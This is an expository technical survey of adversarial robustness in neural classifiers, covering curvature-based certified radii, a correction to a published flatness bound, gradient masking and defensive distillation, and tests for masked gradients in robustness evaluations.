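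Their theory gives conditions under which experts help. Suppose each expert is linear, the routing is fixed, and different experts receive inputs from perpendicular subspaces. A single linear model that fits all the data has a weight vector equal to the sum of the experts' vectors. With E experts of equal length, this sum is √E times as long as each expert's vector, so with 16 experts the mixture's Lipschitz constant is a quarter of the single model's. The result reverses if the second expert's inputs are the negatives of the first's and have the same targets. The best single model then has zero weights, so no perturbation changes its output, while the experts generally have non-zero weights.

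Routing can also make a model more sensitive to its input. In a smooth mixture of two experts with outputs f₁ and f₂, the router contributes ¼|f₁ − f₂|‖s₁ − s₂‖ to the sensitivity at a point where both experts have equal weight, where s₁ and s₂ are the router's weight vectors. If the outputs are 1 and −1 and the router's vectors are 20 apart, this term is 10, even if each expert's output is constant.

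On ImageNet, Puigcerver and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts networks resisted attacks better than ordinary networks that used the same amount of computation, both with and without adversarial training. The mixtures did better even though the attacks often changed which expert received an input, which suggests that the experts overlapped a good deal. But at equal computation a mixture has many more parameters, and larger networks tend to be more robust, so the comparison cannot show that leaving parts of a network inactive in itself protects it.

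Sparsity in the weights can have the opposite effect. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) examined networks in which a few neurons have most of the weight or a few singular values dominate each weight matrix. Such networks are easy to compress, but they magnify perturbations along the dominant directions. For example, a matrix might have 100 singular values whose squares sum to 100. If the values are all equal, each is 1, and the matrix cannot stretch any vector. If four equal values account for the whole sum, each is 5, and the matrix makes a perturbation in one of those directions five times longer.

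Barsbey and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST, using a penalty to make the singular values more unequal while holding the sum of squared weights fixed. As the penalty increased, accuracy under attack fell sharply. The attacks also aligned more closely with the dominant directions and caused larger changes in the hidden features relative to the features' length. Penalties that concentrated the weights in fewer neurons also lowered robust accuracy in a fully connected network, ResNet-18 and a vision Transformer, all trained on CIFAR-10. Attacks on networks without adversarial training could change the input by at most 2/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.125 in ℓ2. Adversarial training raised robustness overall, but the more compressible networks were still less robust.

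More compressible networks were also more vulnerable to universal perturbations, single changes that fool the network on many inputs. Enlarging all the weights made ordinary attacks more effective but did not increase vulnerability to universal perturbations. Barsbey and colleagues review earlier studies of compression in general, which had mixed results. Some found that compression helps robustness, and one found that moderate sparsity helps but extreme sparsity hurts.

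None of this shows that activation sparsity makes a network fragile. A block can have rows of equal length and well-balanced singular values and still use a different 5% of its neurons for each input. Peng and colleagues measured fairly similar singular values in deep layers, which is the safer case in Barsbey and colleagues' analysis. But counting active neurons cannot distinguish such a block from one whose few active neurons have very large weights.

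The ordinary and modified ViTs would allow a direct test of whether extra sparsity brings any robustness, because the modified one is clearly sparser and almost as accurate. The test would measure the feature gradients of both networks and attack both at the same perturbation sizes. The modified ViT may not have smaller gradients, because an active J-SquaredReLU neuron with pre-activation 0.5 has a slope of 1.5, compared with 1 for ReLU. The squared slope is 2.25, which is enough to cancel the fall in active neurons from 10.4% to 4.6% if the gradients g stay the same.

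## From a small gradient to a radius of guaranteed robustness

A small gradient at a point doesn't limit how much the loss can rise a given distance away unless the gradient's growth over that distance is also bounded. For example, suppose that moving a distance t in some direction raises the loss by 100 × max(0, t − 0.01). The slope and curvature are both zero at t = 0, but moving 0.03 raises the loss by 2.

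### Why a guarantee needs a bound on curvature

Let g be the gradient of the loss at a feature x, and suppose the curvature of the loss is at most M in every direction, at every point a perturbation could reach. After a move of length s, the slope is then at most ‖g‖ + Ms. Adding up the slope along a perturbation d gives

L(x + d) − L(x) ≤ ‖g‖‖d‖ + ½M‖d‖².

Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerance ε and solving for the length of d gives a certified radius:

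ρ = 2ε / (‖g‖ + √(‖g‖² + 2Mε)).

This radius reduces to the first-order estimate ε/‖g‖ when there is no curvature. If the gradient is zero, the radius is √(2ε/M), so the guarantee is limited even then.

In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues derive an equivalent formula by assuming that the loss is quadratic near the point and using the curvature there as M. This gives an estimate rather than a guarantee, because the curvature may be higher a short distance away. They point out that the class scores of a ReLU network have zero second derivatives at almost every input, but their slopes jump wherever a neuron switches on or off. They therefore measure curvature by comparing gradients a small distance apart.

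Their attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 suggest how quickly the gradient changes as the attack moves away from the original image. With changes of up to 4/255 per colour value, a one-step attack using only the gradient at the original image left 38.0% of the test images correctly classified, while an attack that recomputed the gradient over 20 steps left 0.2%. After fine-tuning on adversarial examples, which greatly reduced the curvature, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%.

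Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, measured gradient length and curvature at the input of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100 without adversarial examples. The radii in the table come from putting their averages into the formula with ε = 0.5. These radii are illustrations, since averages measured at test images cannot certify robustness.

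| Training | Gradient | Curvature | Radius from gradient alone | Radius with curvature | Accuracy under attacks of ℓ2 length 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 6,062 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 37.6% |
| Curvature penalty | 22.0 | 1,144 | 0.023 | 0.016 | 39.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 777 | 0.056 | 0.026 | 61.1% |
| Both penalties | 9.9 | 154 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 63.4% |

For the standard network, ignoring curvature makes the radius 2.5 times too large. But reducing curvature alone raised accuracy under attack by only about 2 percentage points, while the gradient penalty raised it by more than 23. Curvature seems to matter more for longer perturbations. At length 0.2, adding the curvature penalty to the gradient penalty raised accuracy from 38.1% to 42.7%.

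### Walter and colleagues' bound

Walter and colleagues tried to derive a certified radius from flatness. They look at the last layer, which multiplies a feature φ(x) with m entries by a weight matrix W to get scores for k classes. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities ŷ_j. For cross-entropy loss they find a closed form for a simplified version of relative flatness, which they call relative sharpness because large values mean a sharp minimum:

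κ = ‖W‖² ‖φ(x)‖² Σ_j ŷ_j(1 − ŷ_j).

Here ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The last factor measures uncertainty. With two classes, it is 0.18 when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and about 0.02 when they are 0.99 and 0.01.

The next step rewrites a change of input as a change of weights. Let ξ be an input within distance δ of x, let C be the Lipschitz constant of the layers that compute φ, and let r be a lower bound on the length of φ(x). The feature then moves by at most Cδ. An orthogonal matrix A can turn φ(x) to point in any direction, so one can write the new feature as φ(ξ) = φ(x) + ΔAφ(x), with Δ at most Cδ/r. By the identity behind Petzka and colleagues' feature robustness, this shift has the same effect on the scores as changing the weights from W to W + ΔWA. Expanding the loss in Δ bounds its change by

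Δ‖W‖‖∇_W L‖ + ½Δ²κ + Δ³kmC³/24.

The last term bounds the effect of the third derivatives for inputs of length at most 1. Walter and colleagues then assume that the weights are at a minimum, drop the first term and substitute the limit on Δ. This is their Proposition 8:

L(ξ) − L(x) ≤ δ²C²κ/(2r²) + δ³kmC⁶/(24r³).

Proposition 9 applies this bound to every example in a dataset, assuming the average loss is at a minimum, and solves for δ to get a certified radius. Flatter minima have larger radii, but as κ approaches zero, the radius levels off at (r/C²)(24ε/km)^{1/3}. With 10 classes, 512 features, r = 5, C = 10 and ε = 0.1, this limit is about 0.004. With C = 100, it is about 0.00004. The paper's general formula for the radius contains an algebra error, because the proof divides the terms of the cubic equation by different coefficients. Solving the equation numerically avoids this error.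 Where the quadratic term dominates, the solution is about (r/C)√(2ε/κ).

Walter and colleagues (ICLR 2026) use the bound to argue that flatness implies "local but not global adversarial robustness", and say they do not intend it as a tight practical guarantee. The bound could support that argument even if it is loose, as long as it is valid.

### The missing first-order term

Opazo showed in September 2026 that the bound is invalid. At a minimum of the average loss, the gradients of individual examples cancel but need not be zero, so the first term of the expansion remains for each example. Proposition 8 avoids this problem by assuming that the loss on the single example is at a minimum. With softmax and cross-entropy, no such minimum exists at finite weights unless the feature is zero, because raising the correct class's score always lowers the loss.

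The missing term is the feature gradient in another form. Let e_y be the vector with a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. The gradient with respect to W is (ŷ − e_y)φᵀ, and the feature gradient is g = Wᵀ(ŷ − e_y). For a feature shift d = ΔAφ, the first-order change in the loss is the inner product of g and d. The proof drops this term, which matters most for small perturbations. A shift of length s along g raises the loss by about s‖g‖, while the remaining terms shrink like s² and s³, so they are too small to bound the rise once s is small enough, whatever their coefficients.

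Opazo's counterexample has two classes and a single feature equal to the input x, so C = 1. All three training examples have x = 1; two have label 1 and one has label 0. The weights W = (0, log 2) give scores of 0 and log 2 at x = 1, and so a probability of 2/3 for class 1. This matches the share of examples with that label, so these weights minimise the average loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to the second weight is −1/3 for each class-1 example and 2/3 for the class-0 example, so the three derivatives sum to zero even though none of them is zero.

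Moving a class-1 example from x = 1 to x = 0.99 raises its loss from 0.40547 to 0.40778, an increase of 0.00232. For the bound, κ is (log 2)² × 1 × 4/9 ≈ 0.214, and r is 0.99, the smallest input allowed. The quadratic term is 0.01² × 0.214/(2 × 0.99²) ≈ 0.0000109, and the cubic term adds less than 0.0000001. The true increase is more than 210 times the supposed upper limit. Almost all of it comes from the feature gradient, which has length (log 2)/3 ≈ 0.231 and contributes 0.00231 when multiplied by the shift of 0.01.

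The certified radius fails in the same way. The published expression gives a radius of 0.0299 for a tolerance of 0.0001. The shift of 0.01 is within this radius but raises the loss by 23 times the tolerance.

In this example identical inputs have conflicting labels, so no weights can fit all three. Large networks usually fit their training data, but the missing term need not be negligible even then. In a two-class model where the correct class has probability p and the two rows of W are a distance D apart, the first-order term for a shift of length s is (1 − p)Ds and the quadratic term is p(1 − p)‖W‖²s². The factor 1 − p cancels in their ratio, which is D/(p‖W‖²s). At a given size of W, a better fit therefore shrinks both terms and leaves the first-order term about as important relative to the quadratic term as before.

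### The repaired radius

Opazo's repair keeps the first-order term and bounds the curvature of the last layer everywhere, not just at the original feature. Let D now be the largest distance between any two rows of W. For a direction u of length 1, the second derivative of the loss along u equals a variance. If one picks a class at random with the predicted probabilities and takes the inner product of u and that class's row, the second derivative is the variance of the result. These inner products all lie in an interval no longer than D. A quantity confined to an interval of length D has a variance of at most D²/4, which it reaches by taking each end value half the time. The curvature is therefore at most D²/4 whatever the probabilities are, and substituting this for M gives

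L(φ + d) − L(φ) ≤ ‖d‖‖g‖ + D²‖d‖²/8,

with the certified radius

ρ = 2ε / (‖g‖ + √(‖g‖² + D²ε/2)).

The result does not require a minimum, a lower limit on feature length or third derivatives. In the counterexample, D is log 2 and ‖g‖ is 0.231, so a tolerance of 0.0001 gives a radius of about 0.00043, roughly a seventieth of the published 0.0299. The loss actually rises by 0.0001 at about the same distance, 0.00043.

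The formula also shows how much reducing the gradient increases the radius. Suppose D = 2 and ε = 0.1. Reducing the gradient's length from 1 to 0.1 increases the radius from 0.095 to 0.36. A further reduction to 0.01 increases it only to 0.44, and a gradient of zero gives 0.45. Once ‖g‖ is well below D√(ε/2), which is 0.45 here, the distances between the class rows limit the radius.

A guarantee about the loss can be converted into one about the predicted label. If the loss stays below log 2, the correct class keeps a probability above ½ and the prediction cannot change. With p = 0.9 the loss is 0.105, so it can rise by ε = 0.588 before reaching log 2. In a two-class model with D = 2, the guaranteed radius is then 0.90. The label actually changes at a distance of 1.10, which is the difference between the scores, 2.20, divided by D. For features entering the last layer, this exact distance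 is easy to compute with any number of classes, so the gradient formula is unnecessary there if only the label matters.

### Measurements on trained networks

Opazo tested the bounds on five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, using the same 2,048 test images for each, for a total of 10,240 network-image pairs. For each pair, Opazo shifted the feature entering the last layer along its gradient by a set fraction of the feature's length. The table uses median ratios to compare the actual rise in loss with the quadratic term that the published bound retains and with the repaired bound.

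| Shift as a fraction of feature length | Pairs where the loss rose more than the quadratic term | Omitted term ÷ quadratic term | Repaired bound ÷ actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 100% | 1,060 | 1.04 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 106 | 1.39 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 10.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.003 | 100% | 3.5 | 12.6 |
| 0.01 | 98.3% | 1.06 | 38 |

So the omitted term matters in trained networks as well as in the three-point example. At a tolerance of 0.1, the radius calculated from the quadratic term alone was too large for 24.4% of the pairs, because a shift within that radius raised the loss by more than 0.1.

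The repaired bound held in every test. It is almost exact for tiny shifts but loose for larger ones, because it uses the greatest possible curvature. The curvature reaches D²/4 only if the two classes with the most distant rows each have a probability of ½, and most predictions are far more confident. At a shift of 1% of the feature's length, a bound 38 times too high corresponds to a certified radius of roughly 15% of the true one.

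### Equivalent weights with different bounds

The published expression has a second defect besides the missing term. Adding the same vector to every row of W shifts all the scores equally, so the softmax predictions stay the same, but it changes ‖W‖² and therefore κ. In the counterexample, replacing the weights (0, log 2) with (−½ log 2, ½ log 2) halves κ, so the true increase becomes about 420 times the bound. Adding 100 to both weights makes κ so large that the bound, at about 0.46, holds but is useless. The repaired radius avoids this because it depends only on g and on differences between rows, which a common shift leaves unchanged.

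Subtracting the average row from every row gives the smallest possible κ. In the five ResNets as trained, κ started at 1.10 to 1.12 times this minimum, and weight decay brought that ratio close to 1. Setting one class's row to zero, another standard convention, doubles κ on average over the choice of class.

The defect matters more when κ is part of the training objective. Opazo made 45 pairs of networks with identical predictions, shifting one network in each pair so that its κ was 100 times larger. After a single training step with κ in the objective, the predictions differed in every pair. In all five pairs of fully trained ResNets, some predicted probabilities differed by 0.99 or more. When Opazo subtracted the average row before computing κ, the two networks in each pair stayed almost exactly equal. The hundredfold increase in κ is deliberately extreme, but it shows that changing κ during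 training is not the same as changing a property of the function the network computes.

### From features to inputs

The layers that compute φ can magnify a change to the picture by a factor of up to C, so a feature radius of ρ guarantees an input radius of only ρ/C. The same division gives a radius at any earlier hidden layer, with C covering only the layers between that layer and φ. By the chain rule, the input gradient is Jᵀg, where J contains the derivatives of the feature with respect to the input, so the input gradient's length is at most ‖J‖‖g‖.

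Dividing by C also cancels the effect of rescaling the features. Making the features ten times larger without changing any prediction multiplies both ρ and C by ten, so the input radius stays the same. A small feature gradient therefore does little to increase the input radius if the earlier layers magnify changes correspondingly more.

The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the usual upper bound on C, which is the product of the constants of the individual layers. A linear layer's constant is its spectral norm, and activation functions such as ReLU have a constant of at most 1. If the product is 100, the feature radius of 0.36 from the earlier example shrinks to 0.0036 at the input. The guarantee then does not cover even a one-level change to a single colour value, which has length 1/255, or about 0.0039.

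*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the product of the layers' spectral norms as arguably the most popular bound for large networks, but says it can be far too high. One reason is that different layers may stretch different directions the most. Suppose one linear layer multiplies the first of two entries by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 10, so the product bound is 100, but together they leave the input unchanged, so their true Lipschitz constant is 1. The bound also ignores the fact that functions such as ReLU never slope downwards, which tighter methods use.

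The gap becomes enormous in deep networks. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) compared the product bound with a lower bound, the largest value of ‖J‖ on a sample of the data. Here J covers the whole network up to its class scores. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the two bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude after training. The upper bound was already around 10²⁷ before training. Vision Transformers have no finite upper bound over all inputs, because attention multiplies features by one another.

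The true constant is probably much closer to the lower bound. Khromov and Singh densely searched the whole input region of a small network with two inputs and found a largest slope of 144, compared with a lower bound of 136 from the training data and a product bound of 389. For a ResNet-18, they measured mixtures of the 1,000 ImageNet images with the largest ‖J‖, and the typical values less than doubled. But a sample can miss a steep region, so dividing ρ by the largest sampled value estimates the input radius without guaranteeing it. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large network.

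Training also tends to increase C. In a fully connected network with layers of 256 neurons, ordinary training increased the lower bound on the constant by a factor of 63 and the upper bound by a factor of 66. Similar growth in the layers below a hidden feature, if it occurs, could offset any reduction in the feature gradient.

A guarantee for one picture needs only a local constant, which limits how far the feature can move from its value at that picture. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) calls this an anchored Lipschitz constant. For tanh, it is below 0.582 at x = 2, while the global constant is 1. The difference can be much larger in a deep network, and Walter and colleagues cite work showing that a large global constant does not imply large local ones. They also note that accurate local constants are computationally infeasible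 for modern networks.

Another approach measures the gradient directly at the input and bounds the curvature of the whole network. An early version, *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020), derives such a bound and also uses it as a training penalty. Entesari and colleagues build their bound up layer by layer. Applied to the last layer and the layers before it, their rule limits the curvature at the input to

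DN + D²C²/4,

where N limits how fast the derivatives of φ can change. Measuring the input gradient avoids the pessimistic product C‖g‖, but the square of C still appears in the curvature. With D = 2 and C = 100, the second term alone is 10,000. Even a zero input gradient then guarantees a radius of at most 0.0045 for a tolerance of 0.1, the same as dividing the feature radius by C. The method also needs smooth activation functions, because the slope of a ReLU jumps and N would be infinite.

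Entesari and colleagues tested their certificates on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14). They could not certify a single test image for either of two standard networks, which classified 80.0% and 61.9% of unaltered images correctly. The proof could not rule out a harmful perturbation within that radius for any image, though some images may not have had one. When they penalised the curvature bound during training, certified accuracy rose to 49.5% and 52.1%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell to 61.2% for the first network and barely changed for the second, at 62.1%. For another network trained with the penalty, the method certified 47.2% of the images and 48.5% survived a PGD attack, so the certificate was nearly as strong as possible. Training with the penalty used no adversarial examples, but unlike ordinary training, it explicitly made the networks easy to certify.

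## Telling robustness apart from confidence

Few networks have a usable bound on curvature, and without one, a small feature gradient may only mean that the network is confident. Logistic regression shows how much confidence alone can shrink the gradient. Suppose the weight vector w has length 10 and a correctly classified example has the score w·x = 1. The predicted label changes at the decision boundary, where the score is zero, and the nearest point on it is 1/10 = 0.1 away. Multiplying w by a positive number changes the probabilities but not the labels or the boundary. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to x has length (1 − p)‖w‖, where p is the probability of the correct label. The table shows this gradient length, and the loss as x moves straight towards and past the boundary.

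| w multiplied by | Gradient length at x | Loss at x | Loss after moving 0.08 | Loss after moving 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.0045 | 0.00005 | 0.13 | 2.1 |
| 50 | about 10⁻¹⁹ | about 10⁻²² | 0.00005 | 10 |

In every row, a move of 0.1 changes the label. In the last row the gradient is practically zero, but a move of 0.12 raises the loss to 10. Very low confidence also shrinks the gradient. Multiplying w by 0.01 gives a probability of 0.5025 and a gradient of length 0.05, and the boundary is still 0.1 away.

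The same thing happens in deep networks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out the cross-entropy gradient for any number of classes. Collecting its terms gives

∇L = Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇(z_i − z_y),

where z_i is the score of class i, p_i is its probability and y is the correct class. With two classes and margin m, the length of the gradient is (1 − p)‖∇m‖. The first factor depends only on confidence, and the second is the steepness of the margin. This holds at every hidden layer as well as at the input. If p rises from 0.99 to 0.999 while the margin's steepness stays the same, the squared gradient falls by a factor of 100, but the estimated distance to the boundary grows by only half.

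Other losses have similar problems. Squared loss has a zero gradient at an exact fit, as in Ma and Ying's analysis. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards a probability such as 0.9 instead of 1, gives a zero gradient when the predictions match the smoothed labels. If the loss is the squared error of the softmax probabilities, the gradient is nearly zero even on examples that the network gets confidently wrong.

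Relative flatness doesn't solve the problem either. It stays the same under rescalings that leave every prediction unchanged, but multiplying only the last layer's weights changes the probabilities. If x points along w in the logistic example, Walter and colleagues' version of the measure falls from 0.20 to 0.0045 and then to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹. The squared weights in the formula grow by a factor of 2,500, but the curvature shrinks much faster.

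Training can lower sharpness by making the network more confident. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) shows that some solutions fit all the data and are arbitrarily flat, so flatness alone does not ensure good predictions on new data. Whether a large learning rate lowers sharpness by making the network smoother or more confident can depend on the initial weights, so a smaller loss gradient at a higher learning rate could reflect either change. Experiments that measured the gradients of class scores avoid this problem, but those gradients can also shrink when the network becomes less confident, because shrinking all the scores shrinks their gradients too.

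### Rescaling trained networks

Walter and colleagues rescaled the last layer of trained image classifiers in the same way, multiplying its weights by factors from 0.25 to 50 without retraining. Their main results are for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They attacked the original network in 25 small steps, up to an ℓ2 length of 0.025, and then measured the loss of each scaled network along the same paths. The attack was deliberately weak, and the original network still classified 90.33% of the test images correctly.

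Larger factors made the rise in loss smaller, and at the largest it was close to zero for most images. On one example image, the loss of the network scaled by 50 stayed almost constant up to a certain point on the path, then rose sharply. Walter and colleagues call the flat region around an image a basin. Images where the unscaled network was flatter tended to have wider basins, though the correlation was weaker on CIFAR-100. Because this comparison is between images in one network at one scale, it suggests that curvature carries some information about distance once the scale is fixed.

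Under a stronger attack, with changes of up to 8/255 per colour value, the original ResNet-18 classified none of the images correctly. Multiplying the last layer by 100 raised its accuracy under the same attack to 93%, the same as on unaltered images. But the scaled networks misclassified every adversarial example found on the original network, so scaling had only stopped the attack from finding the harmful perturbations, without removing them.

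Walter and colleagues also tested an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Its basins were about 20 times wider than the ordinary network's, but its Hessian trace was also larger (1.0 compared with 0.6), so the network with the smaller trace was the less robust one. They attribute the larger trace mainly to the lower confidence of adversarially trained networks. *SOAR* (2020) reports average confidence on test data of 98% for a standard network and 70% for an adversarially trained one. If those were the probabilities of the correct label on a single image, the factor 1 − p would make the adversarially trained network's loss gradient about 16 times longer at the same steepness.

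### Flat regions where the network is wrong

Walter and colleagues measured the curvature over ten steps of an attack with a limit of 8/255. It rose to a peak near the decision boundary, where the network is least certain, then fell almost to zero as the network became confident in a wrong label. *The Uncanny Valley* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, reported the same pattern for four architectures. On CIFAR-10, the curvature began to fall at around the third step. Adversarial training pushed the flat regions where the network is wrong further from the original images, though stronger attacks could still reach them. In three language models, the attacks rarely reached truly flat regions, which Walter and colleagues attributed to weaker attacks and to text being discrete.

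"Flat" here means low curvature, not a small gradient. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the correct label does not vanish in these regions, although Walter and colleagues write that gradients nearly do. In the logistic example with ‖w‖ = 10, a score of −10 gives a curvature of only about 0.005 but a gradient of length almost 10, so the loss keeps rising in a nearly straight line. Someone monitoring a network in use doesn't know the correct label and would have to compute the loss for the predicted one. The gradient of that loss does vanish, and it is tiny whether the network is confidently right or confidently wrong.

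This is also why a test average should include misclassified examples. Suppose that in the logistic model, 99% of test examples have a score of 1 and the other 1% are misclassified, with a score of −1. The mean squared gradient is about 7.7. Multiplying the weights by 10 raises this mean to about 100, almost all of it from the misclassified examples, but lowers the mean over correctly classified examples from 7.2 to 0.00002.

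### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, an early method, made gradients extremely small without making networks much more robust. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained a network, dividing its class scores by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax. They then used its predicted probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same size at the same temperature. At test time, they ran the second network without the division.

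With distillation at T = 100, the gradients that an attack would use had an average size below 10⁻⁴⁰ on 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for a network trained without distillation. The attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while ordinary accuracy changed little. Papernot and colleagues concluded that distillation had made the networks smoother.

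Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found a simpler explanation. A network trained with its scores divided by 100 learns scores about 100 times larger. On average, the absolute values of the scores added up to 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. Without the division, the softmax gives one class a probability of almost exactly 1, and the gradients nearly vanish. After Carlini and Wagner restored the division while searching for perturbations and made two other small changes to the attack, it succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images.

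Their follow-up, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), used attacks based on differences between class scores, and these succeeded on every image they tried. The average ℓ2 change needed was 2.2 for the distilled MNIST network and 1.76 for the ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.60 for the distilled network and 0.33 for the ordinary one. Distillation less than doubled the average distance to an adversarial example, while Papernot and colleagues had reported that it made gradients up to 10³⁰ times smaller. Across MNIST networks trained at temperatures from 1 to 100, temperature had almost no correlation with the average distance to an adversarial example (−0.05).

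Saturation also affected the networks trained without distillation. In the MNIST experiments, the average gradient of one attack objective was about one millionth at the original images and 0.5 at the nearest adversarial examples.

### Masking in other defences

Gradient masking has causes besides confidence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that were claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker. Some contained steps with no useful derivative, some added randomness, and others ran such long chains of computation that the gradients vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not rely on masking,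 kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under changes of up to 0.031 (about 8/255).

As recently as 2024, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* called masking one of the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and then fails. It reported that two existing tests would have exposed masking in the defence it examined. One test plots the loss over a plane that contains the direction towards a known adversarial example. The plot had many spikes and local minima where a gradient-based search could get stuck.

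Masking can also happen by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes trained classifiers for voting ballots that often gave one class a probability of exactly 1. In two of the networks, limited numerical precision then made the gradients exactly zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, any probability within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 rounds to 1, and a two-class model reaches that point at a margin of only about 17.

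Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, isolated the effect of confidence in text classifiers. They lowered the temperature of a film-review classifier, which raised its average confidence from 97.1% to 99.98% without changing any predicted label. Accuracy under a word-substitution attack rose from 17.8% to 54.4%, but fell back to 17.8% when the attacker recalibrated the temperature before searching for substitutions. Normalising gradients during training, without changing the temperature, had a similar effect, with accuracy of 47.2% under the attack but only 18.8% after recalibration.

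The word-substitution attack used no gradients. It chose words by how much they changed the predicted probability, but in a saturated network these changes, like the gradients, are too small to guide the search. A gradient-free attack that relies on predicted probabilities is therefore not a sufficient check of robustness.

### Dividing the margin by its gradient

The margin-based distance of Jiang and colleagues removes the effect of scale. In the logistic example, multiplying the weights by s makes the margin s and the length of its gradient 10s, so their ratio is always 0.1.

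With several classes, the estimate should use the smallest ratio of margin to gradient length across all wrong classes, because the runner-up is not always the easiest class to reach. If the runner-up has a margin of 2 and a gradient of length 4, its estimated distance is 0.5, while another class with a margin of 3 and a gradient of length 15 is only 0.2 away. If the attacker's limit applies to each entry separately, the estimate should instead divide each margin by the sum of the absolute values of its gradient's entries.

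Treating the classes separately also avoids a cancellation that can make the loss gradient vanish at moderate confidence. Suppose the correct class has probability 0.8 and two wrong classes have 0.1 each. If the gradients of z_i − z_y for the wrong classes are (5, 0) and (−5, 0), the loss gradient is 0.1 × (5, 0) + 0.1 × (−5, 0) = (0, 0). But each margin z_y − z_i is log 8 ≈ 2.08, so if the scores are linear, a shift of about 2.08/5 ≈ 0.42 in either direction along the first coordinate would reach a decision boundary.

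Some evidence suggests that class scores are close enough to linear for this estimate to be useful. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* found, on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, that the target class's score changed almost linearly along the straight path from the image to an adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9. This suggests that scores are easier to extrapolate than a saturated loss, though the gradient at the starting point may still give the wrong distance.

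The estimate fails if the scores themselves saturate. Suppose the margin is tanh(10x) and the input is x = 1. The boundary is at x = 0, so the true distance is 1, but the slope at x = 1 is only about 8 × 10⁻⁸, so the ratio gives a distance of about 12 million. Dividing by the gradient removes the effect of the last layer's scale, but not the effect of saturation in earlier layers.

More elaborate gradient measures can fail in the same way. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced CLEVER, a score that estimates robustness from sampled gradients instead of running an attack. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) showed that a staircase function can make the score too high, because the function is flat on each step and changes only in jumps, which sampled gradients miss. CLEVER therefore does not give a true lower bound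 on the size of a harmful perturbation.

### Checking the measure and the attack

One can test whether a measure depends on confidence by multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 0.1 and by 10, then measuring again. The predicted labels stay the same, so a measure of distance to the decision boundary should too. The loss gradient, the Hessian trace and relative flatness all fail this test. Opazo's repaired certificate remains valid at every scale, but its radius shrinks as the weights grow. The margin ratio passes, changing only by rounding error.

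The same test works for attacks. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network where almost every entry of the loss gradient was zero and an ordinary PGD attack was ineffective. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to give a lower, much more accurate estimate of robust accuracy. They also propose an attack objective that divides the gap between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring other class by another gap between scores, so scaling all the scores doesn't change it. A modified version of this objective overcame the zero gradients in the ballot classifiers.

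An evaluation should combine several kinds of attack, since each can fail for its own reasons. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines attacks on the loss and on score differences with a random search that needs no gradients. On more than 50 published models, it almost always found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, by more than 10% for 13 of them. Another useful test is to apply perturbations found on a similar, less confident network, though in Raina and colleagues' experiments this exposed only part of the false robustness.

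Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than one that takes many steps.
- An attack without access to the network's gradients does better than one with access.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- A much larger perturbation limit does not make the attack much more successful.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some examples.

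Any of these is a reason to distrust the reported robustness. Their absence proves little, because the list does not cover every form of masking, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

### Comparing gradients at the same confidence

The loss gradient is still informative when confidence is held fixed. In a two-class model, the probability p determines the margin, log(p/(1 − p)). Dividing this by the steepness ‖∇L‖/(1 − p) gives the estimated distance to the boundary:

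distance ≈ (1 − p) log(p/(1 − p)) / ‖∇L‖.

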